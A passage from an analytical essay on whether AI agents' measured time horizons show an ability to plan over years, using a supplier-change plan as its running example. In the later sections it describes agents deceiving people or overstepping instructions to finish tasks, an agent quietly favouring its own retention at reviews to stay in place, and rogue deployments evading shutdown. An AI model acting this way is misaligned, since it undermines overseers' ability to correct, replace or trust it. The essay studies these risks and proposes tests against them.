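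| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate score comes from giving every country the same chance of change, equal to how often change happened. Nobody could have known those rates in advance, so beating them is an achievement. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half the base-rate error. On borders, specialists and non-specialists alike beat the base rate by a third at five years but by only about an eighth at 25 years.

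The nuclear specialists seem to have known things that stayed true. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

Still, the study is small, and only those three countries changed status. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. The results show only that some 25-year forecasts are possible.

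The forecasters also made a mistake that matters for any long plan. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 20% risk over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little. In the supplier plan, a 10% yearly chance that the new supplier gets into financial trouble becomes 27% over three years, and a manager who treats the three-year risk as "about 10%" will prepare too little. This error comes from the planner, and an AI can avoid it with one line of arithmetic.

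### How human plans turn out

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 47.9% met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. So about one in six of the projects that met their budget also finished on time, and only one in 17 of those delivered the benefits. Benefits usually arrive last, as the savings do in the supplier plan.

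Projects go over budget partly because the world is unpredictable, but Flyvbjerg also blames optimism and planners who understate costs to get approval. The type of project matters too. Solar power projects overran their budgets by 1% on average, and Olympic Games by 157%. Builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times and learn as they go, whereas an Olympic host usually starts from scratch. A planner who looked up how similar projects had turned out, and had no reason to understate costs, would forecast better than many people do. An AI could do that, although an agent trained to get its budget proposals approved might also learn to understate costs.

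Organisations also succeed with strategies they never planned. Henry Mintzberg and James Waters, in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), define a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions, which lets them compare what leaders intended with what the organisation did. A deliberate strategy is one that leaders intended and carried out, while an emergent strategy is a pattern that forms without anyone having intended it. A perfectly deliberate strategy would require leaders with precise intentions, an organisation in which practically everyone shared them, and surroundings that were fully predictable, harmless or under the organisation's control. Mintzberg and Waters thought few strategies, if any, would be purely deliberate or purely emergent.

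Scalyr's turn towards fast data processing was largely emergent. The supplier plan could change in a similar way. During the trial, staff might discover that most of the complaints come from errors in the organisation's own records, and that correcting them saves more than any new supplier would. A sensible manager would then drop the change of supplier, although anyone judging the manager against the original plan would record a failure.

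People almost never write down a three-year plan at the start and then complete it, so it is fairer to compare an AI with an ordinary organisation, which overruns, changes its plans and sometimes gives up. An agent whose multi-year plans failed half the time might be better than the managers it replaced. But nobody has measured how often ordinary managers succeed at a plan like the change of supplier, so there is no human figure to compare with an agent's.

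### The case that long-range skill runs out

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that the world's unpredictability cancels much of the advantage a superior AI would have in long-range planning. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields and assume for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI that can plan over years. But its rivals would be people with AI tools for short tasks such as engineering and computer security. To dominate them, the AI would need a large advantage in long-range planning itself.

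Sophisticated forecasts are much more accurate than simple rules at short range, but they probably lose this advantage at long range, because small unknowns grow with time until both do equally badly. Weather forecasters, for instance, do no better than historical averages beyond about two weeks.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. By the same arithmetic, a player who knows the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six bounces, and measuring it 10,000 times more precisely adds only six more. If business or politics worked like this, an enormously more capable planner could predict only slightly further ahead.

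Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run by an AI. An AI adviser can explain how a decision should improve something people can measure, such as market share. The AI chief executive would therefore gain an advantage over the human only from strategies too intricate to explain, like a chess computer's queen sacrifice. Its board would have to follow those strategies blindly for years, and they think few boards would. The supplier plan has the same obstacle, because the agent must defend it at three budget rounds and to managers who never approved it.

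Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker. They cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, where doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, but chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged only 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But in the same data, chief executives of medium-sized companies averaged 0.6 and those of small ones 0.4, so ability seems to matter more as companies get bigger. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation, that companies may have to accept less intelligence to get other qualities, such as charisma. Leaders would then have lower scores even if intelligence helped them a lot.

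The simulated company NovaMind provides some support for the argument, since the rule-based program made more money there than any AI model.

### Where a better planner could still gain

Critics agree that chaos sets limits but doubt that people have reached them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if unpredictability made long plans useless, they would be useless to people too, yet people build railways and run space programmes. The room for better foresight depends on how much regularity in the world people have yet to discover. As a small example, specialists answering Tetlock's nuclear questions could see patterns 25 years ahead that well-educated non-specialists missed. AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

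Small advantages can also add up. A planner who picks the better of two options 55% of the time does barely better than a coin toss on a single choice. Over 100 choices, the planner has an 82% chance of choosing correctly more than half the time, compared with 46% for the coin. A small advantage can also decide a contest, for example when a general can forecast the weather one day further ahead than the enemy.

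This kind of advantage has little opportunity to help in the supplier plan, because so much depends on one choice of supplier. An AI that made the same sort of choice for 100 organisations would benefit far more from the advantage than any one of them would notice. Each organisation's managers would see only one result, so they could not easily tell whether the AI was skilled or lucky.

A planner can also prepare for several outcomes without knowing which will happen. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a good planning system would make plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. The supplier plan could do this with a staged contract. As before, going ahead at month 12 costs another £60,000 and saves £200,000 if the change works. Suppose the new supplier charges an extra £10,000 for the option to leave at month 18, when the organisation will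 have spent only £20,000 of the £60,000. The organisation continues if the early evidence looks good and otherwise leaves with no savings.

| Real chance that the change works | Single commitment | Stages, early evidence always right | Stages, early evidence right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £60,000 | £66,000 | £43,600 |
| 25% | −£10,000 | £10,000 | −£4,000 |

With perfect evidence at month 18, the staged contract is better in both cases, and the agent hardly needs a forecast at month 12. If the evidence is right only 80% of the time, the contract costs £16,400 if the 60% forecast was correct and saves £6,000 if the real chance was 25%. Since the supplier plan gives no clear result before month 30, the evidence at month 18 may be right less than 80% of the time. Flexibility can therefore only partly replace foresight, and it does so poorly when the evidence comes late.

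The strongest reply is that a planner can change what happens as well as predict it. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright, where its position is easy to predict. The agent in the supplier plan could write penalties for late delivery into the contract, meet the supplier every month and involve likely future managers early. If those steps raised the chance of success from 60% to 70%, they would be worth £20,000 even if the agent's forecasts did not improve.

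Steering a plan takes constant attention, however. AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grew. That favours AI agents, which can follow up every small problem more easily than a manager with two hours a week to spare. But other people also try to steer the outcome. The old supplier may offer the new managers a discount, and a rival department may want the money.

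On the hardest part of the supplier plan, Barak and Edelman are probably right that no planner at month 12, however intelligent, can know who will take over the management or whether the new supplier's best engineer will leave. But the planner only needs to expect a change of management, prepare a case to put to the new manager and keep a way out, which takes diligence rather than unusual foresight. An AI could do better than many human managers here by neglecting fewer of these tasks, even with almost no advantage in guessing what the supplier will be like in month 30.

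### AI forecasters in 2026

Until recently, AI models forecast worse than skilled people even at short range. In summer 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus entered a bot in its own contest, the Metaculus Cup, and it came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A year later, AI systems took the top two places. It was the first time an AI had won the Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The leading systems come mostly from specialist companies that build software around a general model, so better models account for only part of the improvement.

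Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

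The leading AI models have probably matched superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) on another test, ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But some ForecastBench questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line*, a sceptical reanalysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, people and models could have done about as well by copying the market price, but an organisation choosing a supplier has no such price to copy.

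All the Metaculus questions in these comparisons had answers within months. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring questions covered events from January to May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The summer questions ran from May to August. The tie therefore concerns forecasts up to about five months ahead, but in the supplier plan the agent needs a forecast for 18 months ahead when it decides whether to give notice.

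The systems that won the Cup cannot yet have a record of forecasting a year ahead. A live year-ahead forecast must have been made before December 2025 to have a result by December 2026. The bots of mid-2025 trailed the professionals badly, so their year-ahead results would reveal little about today's systems. Testing a new model on old questions is quicker but unreliable, because the model may have had access to the outcomes.

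Planning also requires conditional forecasts. Forecasters in a contest might predict whether a company's costs will fall, but a planner needs to know whether they will fall if the company changes supplier. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the models are still worse than the top superforecasters.

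Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Companies often change supplier when the old one is performing badly, and costs might have fallen anyway once its performance recovered. A forecaster could then rightly predict lower costs after a change that did nothing to lower them. To test whether a decision caused an outcome, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed.

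Forecasters are especially bad at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. One surprise at those odds proves little, but Alexander describes forecasters underestimating AI year after year. If the supplier sells payroll software, the agent has to judge which company's product will still be worth having in month 30, which may depend heavily on what AI can do by then.

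Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, raises the question of whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. The next few seasons at Metaculus should help answer it. If the best bots pull well ahead of the professionals, people must have been missing evidence they could have used. If both level off at about the same score, events are probably too unpredictable for either to do better, at least a few months ahead.

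## What does a time horizon tell us about an AI that might work for years to stay in place?

An organisation that wants to change supplier has to foresee much of the next three years, while its existing supplier only has to be there when they end. An AI agent that already ran an organisation's payroll or purchasing would be in much the same position as the existing supplier. It might stay for years without trying to, because staff forget how to do the work, other software comes to rely on the agent, and a replacement costs more each year. Old payroll programs, which have no time horizon, have lasted for decades this way.

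The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, makes a similar distinction for whole societies. In a passive loss of control, people rely so heavily on AI that they can no longer direct it. In an active loss of control, AI systems act to undermine control. Time horizons have little bearing on passive loss of control, but they might matter for an agent that worked for years to become costly or difficult to remove.

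### What a deliberate effort would demand

An AI that worked for years to stay in place would have to do each piece of work competently. It would also need the other four items in the table, because a plan that takes years involves slow feedback, outside events, irreversible steps and repeated reviews.

| What the effort needs | Does a time horizon measure it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at each piece of work | Yes, mainly for software | METR scores agents on tasks that people have done |
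| A goal that persists | No | The instructions supply the goal, and every run starts afresh |
| A record of progress | Partly | The agent keeps track within one run, but not over months |
| A sense of which decisions matter | Very little | The instructions specify what counts as success |
| Revision after each budget round or change of management | Very little | Agents revise when a program fails, but nobody reopens the decision to do the task |

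An employee who wants to keep a job still wants to keep it the next day, but an agent starts each session with its instructions and notes. Over three years, the organisation would probably replace the model behind the agent several times. The goal of staying in place would survive only if each new model also had it or if it were written in the notes, where people could read it.

The *International AI Safety Report* lists seven AI capabilities that could contribute to an active loss of control, including persuading people, working out what they believe, and recognizing when the AI is being tested. A time horizon is mainly evidence about one of the seven, the ability to carry out plans with tools. The report's definition of that ability includes reaching long-term goals despite obstacles, which METR's tasks barely test.

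*Agent Design Space*, part of an AI textbook, distinguishes an "indefinite horizon" planner, which works towards an end point and ignores what comes after it, from an "infinite horizon" planner, which expects to go on forever. METR's tasks need only an indefinite horizon planner, since they finish when a program scores the result. Staying in place has no such end point. But the textbook's example of an endless job is keeping a walking robot upright, which takes very little foresight because the robot can correct each small tilt as it happens.

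### Does a short horizon rule out a long plan?

Agents usually fail at tasks that take a person much more than a week. One reassuring argument is that resisting removal for years would surely take longer than that, so no current agent could do it. In a related argument, the forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* lists "robust planning and resource acquisition on the scale of years" among the abilities that matter strategically, and predicts that AI will not pose existential risks before agents reach human level at strategy.

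The problem with the argument is that a plan lasting years may require very little work. A plan to stay in place might last three years, like the supplier plan, and span three budget rounds, one contract renewal and one change of management. If each of these five occasions required ten hours of human work, the total would be 50 hours, or less than an hour and a half a month. By Ord's original formula, which does not include the waiting time, an agent with a forty-hour horizon would have a 42% chance of completing those 50 hours without a ruinous mistake. The chance is probably lower for work that involves finance directors, because the forty-hour figure comes from software tasks.

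The agent may not need a plan either. Suppose the organisation has an 80% chance of keeping its AI system at each of the five reviews. The system then has a 33% chance of lasting three years. Now suppose that whenever someone asks the agent for advice, it slightly favours keeping itself in place, and this raises the chance at each review to 90%. The system's chance of lasting three years rises to 59%. The agent considered only the question it was asked each time, but someone reading the minutes afterwards could easily mistake the pattern for a plan. Mintzberg and Waters would have called it an emergent strategy.

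Poor foresight is also less of a handicap for a system that is already in place, and might make little difference. A short-sighted agent would never begin the change of supplier because of the early sacrifice involved, but staying requires no such sacrifice, and many contracts renew automatically unless someone gives notice.

But opportunism can't easily produce a strategy that accepts a loss in year one for a better position in year three, and close scrutiny easily disrupts it. In the example, the agent loses most of its advantage if the organisation asks someone else whether to renew the agent's contract.

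The argument from short horizons is stronger for elaborate plans that people are actively trying to stop. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress is easy to check. The same agents did much worse at problems that required "strategic judgment, stealth, and the ability to model adversaries". This is direct evidence that the agents are weak at such plans, and it is more useful than the number of hours.

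### Does a long horizon imply long plans?

At the latest growth rate, agents will reach a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, in the summer of 2028. That wouldn't necessarily mean they can plan a year ahead. The agents that translated Bun did in 11 days what would have taken three engineers about a year. Agents could reach a 2,000-hour horizon on projects like that without ever waiting a month for a result.

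The longest runs have lasted about a year in real time, and none has clearly shown an agent changing its strategy because of a result that took months to arrive. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) projected that agents might do week-long software tasks by early 2027, and they did so slightly sooner. It also warned that trends from short tasks may not predict outcomes over longer periods, which nobody has yet tested.

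An agent that could plan for years would not necessarily do so. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, first author of *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, described an AI design that separates this ability from the inclination to use it. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives during the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It may be able to predict how its actions would affect the world afterwards, but those effects cannot change its reward, so it has no incentive to pursue them. Cohen accepts that such an agent would be inconvenient for some uses.

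Ordinary agents have no such room, so researchers have to study their behavior. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to seem to have finished. However, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

Anthropic's findings are similar. Its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions, meaning ones that conflict with its developers' intentions, to complete difficult tasks. The system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, describes incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic concluded that these also served the user's task rather than an independent goal, and it found no "long-horizon strategic deception". Misbehaviour aimed at completing a task can do serious damage, but the agent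 has no reason to continue it once the task is over.

A model's training is further evidence about its inclinations. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models on the extremely long or real-world tasks that might reward power-seeking. To check, it had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage power-seeking or broad influence over the world. No environment scored above 18, although the rating failed for a few. The check is slightly awkward because one Claude model was judging the training of another. The report also describes practice at the start of 2026, which could change because developers who want agents to handle longer projects have a reason to train them on longer tasks.

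None of this rules out a patient agent. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing, or act only in ways that nobody would notice, for many months. It considers this very unlikely for current models because it would expect to see cruder failures first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less sure that the company would notice. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. The lack of observed long-term scheming is still decent evidence about the months in which people have used these models, but it is weaker evidence about three years because no current model has been in service that long.

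### Long-term planning in policy proposals and risk reports

In April 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a ban in *Science* based on long-term planning. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better "over a long time horizon". The definition depends on what the system was designed to do, not on the length of task it can finish. It might exclude a coding agent with a forty-hour horizon but would include a crude program that ranked business plans by their expected profit over five years.

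The crude program would remain legal, because the ban applies only to "sufficiently capable" agents. Regulators would therefore need to measure capability, and Cohen suggests using proxies. A time horizon could be one proxy, though it would miss agents whose main strengths lie outside software.

The case for the ban rests on theory. If people might one day withhold an agent's reward, an agent that tries to maximise that reward has an incentive to stop them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal this in a very capable agent. Cohen explains that an agent which recognises a test has good reason to behave well until it has passed. Cohen also stresses that the definition does not by itself imply harm. Some long-term planning agents might be "magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable one that is reliably safe.

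The Centre for Future Generations, a policy institute, has also said that governments that signed an AI summit declaration should prohibit long-term planning agents until developers can make them fully controllable. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which an inspector could probably observe more easily than a designer's intentions.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, relies on measurements instead. Under the heading "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible", it argues that agents can't sustain the operation that a loss of control would probably require, because current agents consistently break down on long tasks, lose track of their progress and struggle with unexpected events. It adds that the time horizons on which agents can operate autonomously have doubled about every seven months since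 2019.

That last step treats human labour time as how long an agent can work alone, which METR lists as a common misreading of its results. The rest of the reasoning is more careful. To cause a loss of control, an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. A time horizon measures only part of the first condition. The report came out in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. By November, anyone reassured mainly by short horizons would have less reason to be.

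Anthropic's risk reports also treat goals and abilities separately. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage strategies. In the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that ambitious harmful actions are very difficult because limits on the model's "ability to implement complex long-term plans" combine with its limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace, and with the company's security and monitoring. Anthropic does not treat the limits on planning as sufficient on their own.

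Some of the evidence about reliability in that report is that Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had, or deleted files by accident. Anthropic takes these everyday mistakes as indirect evidence that the model could not keep a goal hidden across a very large number of interactions. This inference is reasonable because a long deception allows few errors, but it applies less to newer models, which are steadily making fewer of these mistakes.

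In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the August report assesses only the models that existed by mid-July, although it also covers how they might cause later models to be misaligned. A three-year effort would outlast several such reports and most of the models in them.

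METR's first Frontier Risk Report addresses more directly how hard it would be to remove an AI. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

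METR based these conclusions on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used their agents. METR's question has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know how far ahead an agent plans, because an AI that people can shut down whenever they choose is not entrenched, however long its plans are.

### Tests that come closer to years

Researchers could test planning over years more directly than METR's task collection does by having agents resume old projects. A team would stop a project halfway, wait six months while prices, staff and software changed, and then ask an agent to finish it from the notes. Another agent would resume the same project after an hour, and the gap between their results would show how much the six-month wait had hurt performance. Since a pause does not change the agent itself, the test would mostly measure the quality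 of the notes and whether the agent noticed what had changed. It would not test whether an agent would return to the project without being asked.

Researchers could use dated archives to test long-term planning without waiting years for the results. They could give an agent all of an organisation's records up to January 2023 and ask for a three-year plan, a list of the decisions most likely to matter, and forecasts for months 12, 24 and 36. They could then immediately score the forecasts against what happened. But a recent model's training data may include the outcomes, so the test needs private archives or a model whose training data end before 2023. An archive also couldn't show what would have happened if the organisation had, for example, chosen a different supplier.

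Simulated companies could include changes of management. In a version of NovaMind, a new owner might arrive on day 170 and ask for market share instead of cash, and another might decide on day 340 to replace the agent. Researchers would measure how well the agent adapted to the first owner and whether it helped the second with an orderly handover. This is the only one of these tests that would provide much evidence about inclination, but its results would also be the easiest to misread. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine benchmark, and an agent that recognised this test might cooperate only because it thought someone was watching.

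Tests before release also tend to be short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

All of these tests need human baselines, since managers' plans often fail too. METR found it very expensive to time people even on tasks that take hours. If 20 managers each worked on a three-year plan for two hours a week, the work would take about 6,000 hours, and if a fifth of the remaining managers changed jobs each year, only about ten would finish. Reliably telling a 70% success rate from a 50% one takes roughly 90 plans in each group. Managers could play the simulation over a few days instead, but then they would not have time to forget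 why they made a decision, which is part of what makes real plans difficult.

An organisation can learn much sooner whether it depends too heavily on an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions "reliance drills", which check for this. Once a year, staff could run the payroll for a week without the agent and record the cost, the delays and the jobs that nobody remembered how to do. If those figures rose every year, the system would be getting harder to remove. The drill would not show whether the agent had helped cause this, but the organisation would learn of the problem while it could still retrain its staff.
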